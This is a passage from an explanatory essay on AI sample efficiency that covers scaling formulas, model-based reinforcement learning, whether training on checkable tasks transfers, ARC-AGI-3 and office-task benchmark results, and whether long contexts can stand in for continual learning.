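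The form of the equation is also doubtful. Because it adds the two penalties separately, it implies that going from 400 million tokens to 100 million increases the penalty by the same amount for a large model as for a small one. Xu and colleagues trained five sizes of model on four amounts of text and found that the increase was greater for larger models, so they proposed a formula in which size and data interact. When they fitted both formulas to the smaller amounts of text and predicted the results for the largest, their formula's typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for Chinchilla's. *Skaling* (2026) also links the two terms. Its formula cuts the error in extrapolating to larger models by about two thirds on one large set of runs, but it is barely more accurate than Chinchilla's on the most distant predictions. None of this obviously helps the case for size, since the largest models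 in Xu and colleagues' experiments suffered most from a shortage of data.

The formula also describes only one way of training, in which a model usually sees each piece of text once. People may learn from little data by using a different method, and a formula fitted to one method doesn't show what another could achieve.

### Paying for data with computing power

Researchers have found ways for models to learn more from each example, nearly all of which use more computation per example. The largest reductions in the data needed have so far come from model-based reinforcement learning in games. The program learns to predict how its environment will respond to each action, and can then practise using those predictions, so it needs fewer attempts in the real environment.

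DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues published in 2023, learns a compressed model of its environment and trains on imagined sequences of events. With a single set of settings, it matched or beat specialised programs on more than 150 tasks. It was the first program to learn from scratch, without human demonstrations, to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft, a task that takes thousands of decisions in the right order. Its successor, Dreamer 4 (2025), learned to simulate Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, practised only inside that simulation and then found diamonds in the real game. Earlier programs that imitated recorded play did much worse with 100 times as much data. Dreamer 4 needed only 100 hours of recordings that showed which keys the player had pressed to learn most of what actions do.

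EfficientZero V2 (2024) combines a learned model with a search through possible moves, and reprocesses old experience as the model improves. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its median score was 1.29 times the human level. The mean was 2.43 times, but a few very high scores account for much of that, and it beat the human score on only 15 of the games. In Private Eye, a detective game in which points are rare, it scored 100, while people score about 70,000. It tends to fail at games that require long, purposeful exploration. As in the experiment by Dubey and colleagues, people have the advantage of recognising what a game is probably about.

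Language models have no real equivalent of this yet. Developers have had little reason to build a learned simulation for mathematics and coding, because they can run a program or check a proof with less computation than a network needs to predict the result. A learned simulation of a sales negotiation or a month of office work might replace a lot of expensive experience, but nobody has shown one that is broad and accurate enough.

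The simplest way to save data in pretraining is to train on the same text more than once. Earlier work that Stern and colleagues describe found that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as fresh text, but the benefit fades quickly after that. With more passes, a model starts to memorise the text. Developers can prevent some of this with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step so that the network retains only what training often reinforces. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined repetition and strong weight decay with larger models, and averaged the predictions of several models trained separately. At 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's figure for a whole childhood, the combination was projected to need 5.17 times less data than the baseline, given unlimited computing power. For further training on mathematical text, the saving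 was 17.5 times.

Xu and colleagues also trained each model on both normal text and copies of it with random words hidden, so that the model couldn't rely too much on the details of a particular passage. This helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much data.

A model can also write more of its own training text. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, software finds pairs of related documents in the training text, and a model learns to write one from the other. It then writes new documents that present familiar ideas from a different angle. Models with 3 and 6 billion weights learned more from the original and new documents together than from repeated original text. At best, their question answering improved about 60% as much as it would have with 20 times as much original text.

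Lee and colleagues tried something closer to the role evolution might have played. Before a model saw any language, they trained it on cellular automata, grids of cells that change step by step according to a hidden rule. Each grid had a different random rule, so the model had to work out the rule to predict the next step. This training taught the model to look for patterns without teaching it any facts. In their largest test, it lowered perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by 5.7%.

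Stern and colleagues repeated one of the experiments and got a similar improvement, 5.4%. But when they changed the scale of some of the random numbers that training starts from, the ordinary model improved by 9% and the advantage of the automata disappeared. When they held total computing power constant, practice on automata never helped more than training on real text, even text the model had already seen. The models also forgot the automata soon after they began training on language. Practice on automata still helped somewhat when it was added to normal training and the model had only 50 or 100 million tokens of language to learn from, but the benefit was gone by a billion tokens. This roughly fits the idea that built-in habits help most when experience is scarce, as it is for a child, but the benefit was far too small to explain how children learn.

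These savings are far smaller than the gap in language. Multiplying 33 for unlimited size, 5.17 for the combined recipe and 1.3 for hidden words gives about 220, which would still leave Llama's ratio of 75,000 at over 300. Even this calculation counts some of the savings twice, because *Pre-training under infinite compute* already assumes very large models.

### Known causes or a missing algorithm

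Some researchers think the causes described so far are enough to explain the gap. They consider the most dramatic comparisons unfair, because the people are experienced and the networks untrained, or the brains are enormous and the models small. In their view, companies have also had little reason to use data efficiently while there was always more text to collect. They expect the rest of the gap to close with methods that already exist in some form, such as learned simulations, replaying old experience, better rewards and larger models. Most of these methods use more computation per example, so human-like learning would take a machine a lot of computation.

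Byrnes thinks the brain uses a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered, probably a form of model-based reinforcement learning very different from today's. He guesses that a human-level AI could run at human speed on something like one gaming graphics card, and could even train on it from scratch. He bases this guess mainly on his estimate of how much computation the brain performs, and less on sample efficiency.

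The two views conflict most clearly over driving. Patel puts a learner's practice at about 20 hours and says that even counting 16 years of general experience, self-driving companies have used at least a thousand times as much data. Byrnes accepts that comparing 30 hours with a company's whole fleet is unfair. As a fairer test, he proposes giving a general learning program the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, and then 30 hours in a real car. He says no known program could then drive as a person does. If one could, he argues, the car companies would have used it, since that would have been far easier than what they did.

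His opponents answer that such a network might be too big for a car. The computer in recent Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at low precision, thousands of times fewer than the brain has synapses. The Chinchilla formula implies that a model that has to stay small needs more data to perform as well as a larger one. One opponent gave a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. This is a guess, since nobody has run the experiment, and two years is still several hundred times longer than a teenager's lessons. The same opponent conceded that a few ideas were missing, particularly for learning a model of the world that carries over to new tasks. Both sides therefore expect new ideas but disagree about how strange they will be.

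Byrnes also objects to counting only real experience. AlphaZero played about 40 million games against itself, and later programs showed that a learner could do most of that practice by simulating games internally. Such a learner needs few real games, but Byrnes still regards the 40 million as the important fact about how the system learns. A person can't rehearse on that scale, because rehearsing takes up time she could spend taking in something new. It is conceivable that the brain rehearses much faster than real time without anyone noticing, though Byrnes finds this implausible.

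For games, the view that known causes are enough to explain the gap is fairly convincing, since programs with learned models now reach human scores on many games after two hours of play. For language, that view is still mostly a forecast, because the savings researchers have measured leave a factor of hundreds unexplained. This remaining factor doesn't prove that an algorithm is missing, because the estimate extrapolates a formula far beyond the evidence for it and assumes that people and models have learned the same things.

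*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* offers a third explanation, which would make the formula a poor guide to human learning. It proposes that brains generalise well because they are enormous relative to the amount they experience, and that networks trained in the ordinary way settle too early on memorised shortcuts. It suggests training a network of 10 to 100 trillion weights on a small, varied collection of text, in large, disruptive steps that keep forcing it out of those shortcuts. The network would do badly for most of its training and improve late. The small experiments available show no sign of such a jump. With 100 million tokens of text, Xu and colleagues reduced the loss only from 3.42 to 3.35 when they increased the model's size from 257 million weights to 1.4 billion. But their largest model was thousands of times smaller than the proposal requires, and they didn't use its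 training method.

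## Whether training on checkable tasks carries over to unfamiliar ones

Even a learner that needs far too much data could become a general problem-solver if its training were broad enough, and the leading laboratories are betting on this. In the second of his June 2026 essays for Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel describes the plan as training models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of settings. The model is supposed to pick up skills that no single task teaches, such as making progress on an open-ended project for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. Optimists expect this to make up for the weaknesses of today's training without any new ideas, much as more computing power did away with many old research problems in language processing.

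### The precedent of GPT-2

Amodei bases his case on what he saw happen in pretraining. He told Patel in February 2026 that GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text, perhaps a billion words, and that getting better at predicting that text did little to improve its predictions of other kinds. Models began to generalise only with GPT-2, which learned from a much wider range of web pages. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is at an earlier point on the same path. Developers started with maths competitions, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks. He also said that scores rise with the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. But those scores are for the kinds of task a model practises, so they aren't evidence of transfer.

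Patel asked why, if models will soon learn on the fly, companies are paying for training environments that teach them to use Slack. Amodei replied that Anthropic builds environments to collect enough variety for the model to generalise, not to cover every skill, just as nobody designed pretraining to cover every possible sentence. He said he already saw substantial generalisation from tasks a program can check to tasks it can't, though he gave no figures. He was least sure about work such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. If he is wrong, he expects models to master everything checkable and only part of the rest.

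The analogy with GPT-2 has a practical weakness, because GPT-2's varied training data already existed on the web, while developers have to build varied training environments by hand. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, cites an account by Mechanize, a company that sells environments, in which one engineer spends a week building each environment to fix a single failure seen in a leading model. Reed takes this as a sign that training adds skills one at a time, and argues that if it generalised well, the companies would have demonstrated it by now. At a week each, a thousand environments would take about 20 years of one engineer's work, which a large laboratory can easily afford. A million would take 20,000 years, so the approach is practical only if general skill emerges after thousands of environments.

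### Tasks that nobody can repeat

Patel doubts that suitable tasks exist for much of what people do. He was puzzled that models had improved more slowly at clicking through websites and desktop programs than at coding, even though a program can easily check whether, for example, an order went through. Part of the reason is that models see fewer screens than words in pretraining, and that an hour of video fills about a million tokens of context. But Patel thinks people underrate another reason, which is that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run it thousands of times in parallel from the same starting point.

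Coding meets this condition, because a developer can copy a software project a thousand times and start an attempt on each copy. But if a thousand agents tried the same checkout on Amazon's website, Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build a replica of the site instead. This has so far taken a lot of labour, but Patel expects models to become good enough at coding to do it themselves.

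Repetition matters because a single success is weak evidence of what caused it. Suppose an opening line raises a salesperson's chance of closing a deal from 50% to 55%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard would require about 1,600 attempts with the line and 1,600 without it. A good simulator could run them in an afternoon. A campaign manager with a similar idea about elections gets one attempt every few years, against a different opponent each time.

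Patel's other examples are building a business, winning court cases and having a profitable day in the markets. A model can practise parts of these jobs, such as legal research and drafting, as often as its developer likes. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a legal test, Harvey LAB-AA, that gives a model a detailed brief and several documents. On the test's main measure, a submission with a serious factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released on 17 November 2026, passes the test more than twice as often as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But good drafting doesn't guarantee a win in court, and the documents don't include the judge's reaction.

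Reed takes the objection further, arguing that the written record of most jobs consists of descriptions and advice rather than the steps of the work, so training on it is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He adds that a simulator can't fill every gap, because nobody knows what customers or voters will want until they have chosen. His essay reports no experiment, and he warns at the start that its claims are bombastic.

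If Patel and Reed are right, developers can't train directly on such work. Skills from other training might still carry over to it, which Patel calls an open question. He says a model that generalised well enough could have given Lyndon Johnson better advice than Johnson's own instincts in the 1948 Senate race, or built SpaceX from $100 million in 2002. His one piece of evidence against this kind of generalisation is Amodei's remark that models may get worse when they handle longer contexts than they trained on. Patel reasons that if skill doesn't carry over from short work to long work, it is unlikely to carry over from office tasks to founding a company. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark, which was about the length of inputs, not projects.

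### At most one bit per attempt

The philosopher Toby Ord gave a different reason to expect narrow results in Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He calculated how much information a model can receive from its training. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model passes a task with probability p, the average information in a pass-or-fail grade is

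H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail grade provides 1 bit of information on average when the model's probability of passing, p, is 0.5. This drops to 0.08 bits when the model passes 99% or 1% of the time, because the grade is then easy to predict.

Suppose a model takes 10,000 tokens to work through a maths problem that it gets right half the time. The grade provides one bit of information, or 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that a software task that takes a person about an hour and a half would take the model a million tokens. The grade for that task still provides at most one bit, or 0.000001 bits per token. In pretraining, Ord estimates that every token provides about 3 bits for most of training, since grammar and context make much of the text predictable. By these figures, a million tokens of pretraining text contain three million times as much information as the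 grade for the software task.

Ord presents the calculation as an upper limit on what a model could learn, not a measure of what it does learn. Developers can raise the limit by giving partial credit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from each attempt. Bits also differ in value. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment is worth very little.

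Ord hypothesises that the shortage of information in reinforcement learning reduces the breadth of a program's abilities more than their depth. Reinforcement learning has often taken programs far beyond human skill in one narrow field. Training DeepMind's early game-playing systems on one Atari game usually made it harder for them to learn another. DeepMind also had a program that was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses against a child. After the release of GPT-3 and GPT-4, users kept discovering abilities that the developers hadn't known about. Ord expected fewer of these surprises as reinforcement learning became a larger part of training.

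But the arithmetic doesn't imply that what the model learns is narrow. A single bit can strengthen a habit that helps across tasks, such as checking an answer before submitting it, as easily as a trick for one type of problem. Also, DeepMind's programs started from random weights, while reinforcement learning on a language model starts from broad knowledge gained in pretraining.

### Training in one field and testing in another

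A direct test is to train a model on one kind of checkable task and measure it on others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues compared more than 20 published reasoning models and found that most of the ones that did well at mathematics did not carry their gains over to other fields. They then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Copies that learned by imitating worked solutions often lost general abilities, while copies trained by reinforcement learning kept them and also did well in other fields. Imitation may therefore explain why many published models improved so narrowly, and Ord's concern about reinforcement learning looks too pessimistic for a model of this kind.

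In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected 92,000 checkable problems in six fields and found that transfer between fields was limited. Models readily improved at mathematics, coding and science when trained on other fields, but they made real progress at logic puzzles, simulation problems and questions about tables only when trained on those directly. The researchers' explanation is that pretraining text contains a great deal of mathematics, code and science, and much less of the rest.

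This helps Amodei's case less than it appears to, because reinforcement learning seems to transfer best to subjects that pretraining has already covered, while the laboratories need it to transfer to work that barely appears in pretraining text. Both studies used much smaller models than the leading ones and far fewer kinds of task than a laboratory could use, so training on a broader mixture might transfer better.

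### Games without instructions

For leading models the evidence is less direct, because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on. The ARC Prize Foundation tries to avoid this problem by using puzzles that should be new to any system. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. A person needs about 30 seconds per puzzle. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has more complicated rules, and people need about five minutes per puzzle.

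ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) concludes that leading models had probably practised on puzzles similar to the official test puzzles, even though the foundation kept those private. The evidence is that Google's Gemini 3, when given the puzzles as grids of numbers, matched the numbers in its reasoning to the colours that ARC uses, such as green for 3, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. A laboratory can have a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them and train on the solutions that pass an automatic check, millions of times over. Scores on these two tests may therefore measure practice as much as the ability to handle something new.

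ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, consists of small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The controls vary by game and can include up to five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. The games have no instructions, words, numbers or familiar symbols such as a picture of a key. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Each game's first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers gave the private games mostly different mechanics from the 25 public ones to make memorised solutions less useful.

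The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a fairly typical successful person completes a level in h actions and the model takes a, the model's score for that level is

S = (h/a)²

with a limit on the credit for beating people. A model that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Thinking doesn't count as an action. Later levels have more weight, so in a game with five levels the last is worth five times as much as the first.

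The foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games, but it kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished. Many individuals failed, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

| Date in 2026 | Model | What the harness preserved | Games | Score |
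|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Its visible replies | Semi-private | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Visible notes and recent moves | Public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Its reasoning, and summaries of older play | Public | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Notes it chose to keep (Standard harness) | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Its reasoning, and summaries of older play (Provider Adapter) | Semi-private | 99.9% |

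ARC Prize tests commercial models on its semi-private games, which are harder than the public ones. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that Astra, with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

Both September runs used the same weights, so the difference between the runs comes from what the model could keep from one move to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol's July results show how this works. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from old moves and short notes. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score nearly tripled and the model generated about a sixth as many tokens. Low scores under the official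 harness therefore partly measured how well a model could play without its earlier reasoning.

Astra's ability to work out an unfamiliar game comes mainly from its new weights, and the Provider Adapter lets it retain what it has worked out. TNW's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is therefore only half right. As TNW points out, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, well above its best result with the Standard harness. But the adapter contains no strategy for the games, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with similar settings, on easier games. Under the Standard harness, which holds the software constant, the score on the semi-private games rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

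Some harnesses, however, contain human strategies. In an early trial, researchers who had seen three of the public games built harnesses meant to work on all of them. With such a harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Any generalising in that case was the researchers' work, and it was limited.

Astra's result is the best evidence so far that a model can learn something new from very little experience. It is weaker evidence for the laboratories' bet that training on checkable tasks carries over to unfamiliar ones, because a model that had practised on thousands of similar games would also do well, and the scores don't show whether Astra had. The games also have fixed rules and a definite goal, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

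Astra's leap on unfamiliar games didn't come with improvement across the board. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the same as its predecessor. Artificial Analysis replaced that version of the index with harder tasks the next day, so the tie may reflect the limits of the old index more than Astra's ability. But although Astra did better on long office projects and invented fewer facts, it got worse at customer support for banks, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

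### Finishing an office task

Computer work tests generalisation in another way, because each step is familiar but the whole job is long and depends on details in several places. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the model has to file an expense claim, which involves reading the correct amount from messy receipts, comparing orders with an email account and a bank record, responding to an email that arrives halfway through, and asking the user about an inconsistency. The tasks use 31 websites that the researchers host themselves, many of them replicas of the kind Patel had in mind.

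*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) defines the benchmark's two scores. Full completion counts a task only if everything is right, and the partial score is the average credit over all 108 tasks. A typical task has about 27 checkpoints. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports both scores for two newer models.

| Model | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% |
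| Qwen-CUA | 18.5% | 48.4% |

On an older version of the test, where a typical task takes a person two minutes, Opus 4.8 scored 83.5%.

Opus 4.8 got full credit on 20.6% of the tasks, which accounts for 20.6 points of its partial score. The other 34.2 points came from the remaining 79.4% of tasks, so it earned an average of about 43% on the tasks it failed. It would have earned far more on those tasks if it had usually missed only one detail, so the failures were not just occasional slips.

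XLANG Lab's researchers found that the models could operate the programs and write code well. But the models forgot instructions, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and failed to check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. They also struggled with some tasks that people found easy. These findings are close to what Sutskever meant by models that do well on difficult tests and fail at basic things, and they include measurements, which his story of the two bugs does not.

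All three models in the table came out before GPT-6 Astra, and newer ones may do much better. OpenAI's more recent claims about professional work don't show whether they do. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test called Agents' Last Exam, but the score includes partial credit, so it doesn't show how many assignments either model finished.

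A robot test from November 2026 shows the same unevenness in a less familiar setting. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that Artificial Analysis had nine language models write code to control a simulated humanoid robot. Each model had five practice runs per task, could save instructions for itself, and then had to work in rooms it hadn't seen. All nine got full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse. None put any laundry in the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they loaded five dishes in total. The main problem was grasping, which models can learn little about from written text. The control software may also be partly responsible. In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, better controls raised Astra's success at standing bottles upright from five attempts in ten to ten in ten, with no change to the model.

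### Which of Sutskever's claims survive

Models no longer always need more experience than people to learn something new. Within a single game, the best model learns from fewer actions than most people who succeed at the game. But the training that gave Astra this ability still required more experience than people need, and what Astra learns in one game stays in its context.

Astra's results somewhat weaken the claim that models need a checkable reward, because nobody told it the goal of any game or graded its individual moves. But the games did give a clear, automatic signal when it completed a level. None of these tests measures learning from a frown or a vague remark, as an apprentice often has to.

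Practice at mathematics can improve other skills, so it is no longer plausible that reinforcement learning transfers weakly in general. It may still be that transfer is good where pretraining taught the basics and poor elsewhere. This fits the experiments by Cheng and colleagues and perhaps the robot results. If this is right, adding more checkable tasks will improve models at most of what people have written about at length, but much less at work that people learn only by doing.

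Unreliability on easy cases has the most evidence, although that evidence comes from models that are no longer the best. Longer training on repeatable tasks could well reduce it, because a developer can build an office task in which an email arrives halfway through and run it ten thousand times. Developers can't rerun a business or an election this way, so a model would have to learn the habit of checking and asking elsewhere and carry it over.

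## What continual learning is, and whether a long context can replace it

People can't rehearse running a business thousands of times either. They get better by doing it, and Patel thinks AI systems will have to do the same. Whether he is right depends partly on what counts as learning on the job. People in this debate use "continual learning" for anything from saving a note to changing a model's weights.

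### An update rule and three conditions

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a paper that introduces a test of workplace learning, gives a definition broad enough to cover all of these. It treats learning as a series of updates, numbered n = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and s is everything the system has stored outside them, such as notes and instructions for particular tasks. The experience available for an update, e, includes a record of what the model did, what happened next, and any corrections or grades. U is the procedure that turns the old weights and stored state into new ones. It may be a training program that changes θ, a rule for saving notes that changes only s, or both.

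For the bakery assistant, e is Monday's conversation, including the bookkeeper's correction. The harness saves a note that the vans are leased, so s gains one entry and θ stays the same. Under the strict definition given earlier, the model has learned nothing because its weights haven't changed, but under this definition the system of model and notes may have learned something.

It only may have, because U could save nonsense. The paper also requires that updates improve later work and preserve useful earlier abilities. This gives three conditions, which one can check by testing the system in a new conversation before and after the experience:

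- **Lasting gain:** it is better at the kind of task it practised (ΔA > 0).
- **Retention:** it is no worse at what it could already do (ΔO ≥ 0, where O stands for its older tasks).
- **Transfer:** it is better at related tasks that it hasn't practised (ΔB > 0).

Several familiar techniques fail at least one condition.

| Technique | What changes | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Only the context | The gain ends with the conversation |
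| Retrieval, which fetches passages from a fixed library | Only the context | Experience adds nothing to the library |
| Training briefly on each input, then restoring the old weights | The weights, temporarily | The gain disappears with the change |
| Saving a preference, such as British spelling | The stored state | The gain lasts but hardly transfers |
| Training a new model from scratch every year | A separate set of weights | The new model doesn't build on what the old one learned |

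A continual learner should drop old habits when they no longer apply. If the bakery buys its vans, for example, the assistant should stop listing them under rent. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) criticise the field for treating continual learning mainly as managing context and preventing forgetting. They see it as becoming more competent as the world changes.

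### A perfect diary and a monthly update

Suppose an assistant has frozen weights and a diary that records every word of every working day, and it can find any entry at once. On Tuesday it puts the vans in the right column, so the gain lasts, and it keeps its old skills because its weights don't change. Transfer is less certain, because when the bakery leases a coffee machine, the assistant has to find the entry about vans and work out that the same reasoning applies. It meets the definition of continual learning if it does this routinely, but not if it can only look up past answers.

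Byrnes would apply a stricter standard. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he distinguishes information, which helps a system keep track of what is going on, from knowledge, which includes new ways of thinking about the world. In the discussion below the essay, he imagines giving a man from 30,000 BC a database of facts from a thousand textbooks and asking him to invent a cheaper laser scanner. The man would need years of study before he could use any of it. A model's notes are likewise only as useful as the model's understanding of them, and a model with frozen weights can improve only through what it reads.

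The opposite case is a company that collects successful sessions from its users, trains its model on them and releases a new version every month. In *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, nathom accepts that this might produce very powerful coding agents. If the company checks that old skills survive, the model can meet all three conditions in programming, which millions of users do in similar ways. The bookkeeper benefits much less, because her correction reaches the model weeks late, mixed with everyone else's, and the model learns mostly what the sessions have in common. It may learn a lot about bookkeeping without learning anything about her bakeries, so the monthly update counts as continual learning of an occupation but not of any one person's job.

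The delay could shrink if developers trained models more often. In his reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, described a transition in which developers would add a training run on new data, including records of real work, every week and eventually every day. But even daily training would mix the bakery's experience with everyone else's, unless the developer kept separate weights for each customer.

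An apprentice also decides what to learn, for example by practising invoices when she notices that she keeps getting them wrong. *Continual Learning Exam* sorts systems into five tiers. In the lowest tier, fixed rules determine which experience a system learns from and when it updates. The monthly update belongs in this tier. Systems in the next tier make these decisions themselves. According to the paper, current agents show the first signs of this because they can choose what to write in their notes.

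### Patel's case for learning on the job

Patel's June 2025 argument starts from the claim that workers are valuable mainly because they improve. His editors became very good by noticing many small things about what excites him and what his audience likes. Zvi agrees that employers invest a great deal in this, and notes that for years many employees cost them more than they bring in. But he also cites an estimate by Claude that people spend one hour learning for every two hours they work, and that slightly less than half of that learning happens on the job. This is a chatbot's guess, though Zvi finds it reasonable. If it is right, people do slightly more than half of their learning before or away from the job, and a model's training could replace that part.

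Patel next claims that users can teach a model only by writing instructions, and he compares this to teaching the saxophone through written notes. Normally a child blows into the instrument, listens to the sound and adjusts. In his comparison, the teacher instead sends her away at her first mistake, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to another child who has never played. When that child fails too, the teacher improves the notes for the next one. Patel says no child will learn to play this way, however good the notes become.

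In the saxophone example, each child starts from nothing, and breath control is hard to put into words. Patel's own tasks, such as tidying transcripts, are easier to explain than breath control because he can show the model finished examples. His experience of writing essays with a model suggests that examples can convey something of his taste. Zvi therefore considered the loss of what the model had learned at the end of the session a "Skill Issue" and suggested starting each session with a collection of these examples. He also wasn't sure that the saxophone lesson had to fail if the teacher could write millions of tokens of notes and send in the same student, in the same state of mind, as often as she liked.

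Patel had considered some workarounds. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can replace a long session with a summary and carry on. But he found that it then often undid hard-won improvements, because the summary had left out the reasons for them. Zvi had run into this too, and proposed writing the reason in a comment beside the code, where the model would see it before changing anything. *When Memories Get Good* notes that saved memories work the same way as these summaries, and says both should improve as models do.

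Reinforcement learning could change the model itself, but Patel objected that someone would have to build a training task for each part of the job, which nobody had to do for his editors. A model might turn a few comments from its employer into its own practice problems, though he thought this sounded very hard. Greenblatt replied that ordinary further training with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast tasks, but that nobody had made this easy to use. He also thought people learn on the job similarly, by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each experience, but he saw these as differences of degree that were already shrinking.

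Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. His estimate relies on comparing AI with human employees, a comparison Lambert rejects in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. Lambert instead compares AI developers to aircraft designers, who no longer try to copy birds. He expects language-model systems to learn continually, but not as people do. He also quotes François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, asking how adapting to a new task differs from learning on the fly. Under the definition above, the difference is whether the adaptation outlasts the session. Lambert expects better memory features and more powerful models to provide enough lasting adaptation.

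Amodei challenged the conclusion with the example of programming. He told Patel that some Anthropic engineers no longer write any code, and that customers rarely complain that the model doesn't know their codebase. Patel answered that a codebase serves as an external memory, which most jobs don't have. Amodei replied that Patel had then conceded the point for programming, because the model learns by reading the codebase what a new employee might take six months to learn. He thinks a future model could learn to edit Patel's podcast by studying past interviews, past edits and audience comments, and by asking the staff questions.

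This narrows the disagreement to how much of a job a model can reconstruct from records. A record of edits shows which passages an editor cut, but often not why, so the model would have to infer the reason or ask. Patel's argument therefore doesn't show that every job requires changing the model's weights. It is more convincing for jobs in which people learn things they couldn't write down or explain if asked.

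### Five hundred days in one context

Amodei thinks that broad training plus in-context learning may be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he isn't certain. He described in-context learning as a slightly weaker and shorter-term version of learning on the job, and said that a million tokens could amount to days of human learning. A longer context would cover more of a career. If a job produces 30,000 tokens a day, about two working years make

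30,000 × 500 = 15,000,000 tokens,

which is about 20 times the length of *War and Peace*.

The main cost is memory for the KV cache, the working record of the context. For every token, each layer of the network stores keys, which later tokens use to find relevant material, and values, which they read. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with eight sets of keys and values in each. Each key or value consists of 128 numbers of two bytes, which gives the 320 kilobytes per token mentioned earlier:

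2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes.

Fifteen million tokens would fill 4.9 terabytes, about a third of the fast memory in a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. That would be too expensive for an AI doing one bookkeeper's job.

Newer models need far less. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an open-weight model in which several layers share the same keys and values, and each number takes only four bits. Its main cache needs 890 bytes per token, about 437 times less than DeepSeek's first model. The same two years would fit in

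15,000,000 × 890 = 13.35 gigabytes.

The same rack could hold about a thousand such records if it didn't also have to store the model's weights. Memory for a long context therefore looks like an engineering problem, as Amodei said. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also presents efficient long contexts as a foundation for future work on online learning, in which a system learns from experience as it arrives.

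The model accepts only a million tokens, however, so 15 million is an extrapolation. Generating each new token would also take more computation. It takes about a quarter more at a million tokens than at 4,000. If the extra computation keeps growing in proportion to length, a token at 15 million would take nearly five times as much as one in a short conversation, and some employers would gladly pay for that.

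The weakest part of the calculation is the figure of 30,000 tokens a day, which is reasonable for someone who mostly reads and writes but too low for some other jobs. An hour of video takes about a million tokens, so the whole 15-million-token context would hold only 15 hours of footage, or two days of a video editor's work. Coding agents also generate a lot of text. Ord guesses a million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour and a half, so the context would cover about three working days. It can't hold a complete record of these jobs, so someone has to summarise each day first, and Patel's problem returns because the summaries leave out the reason for a decision.

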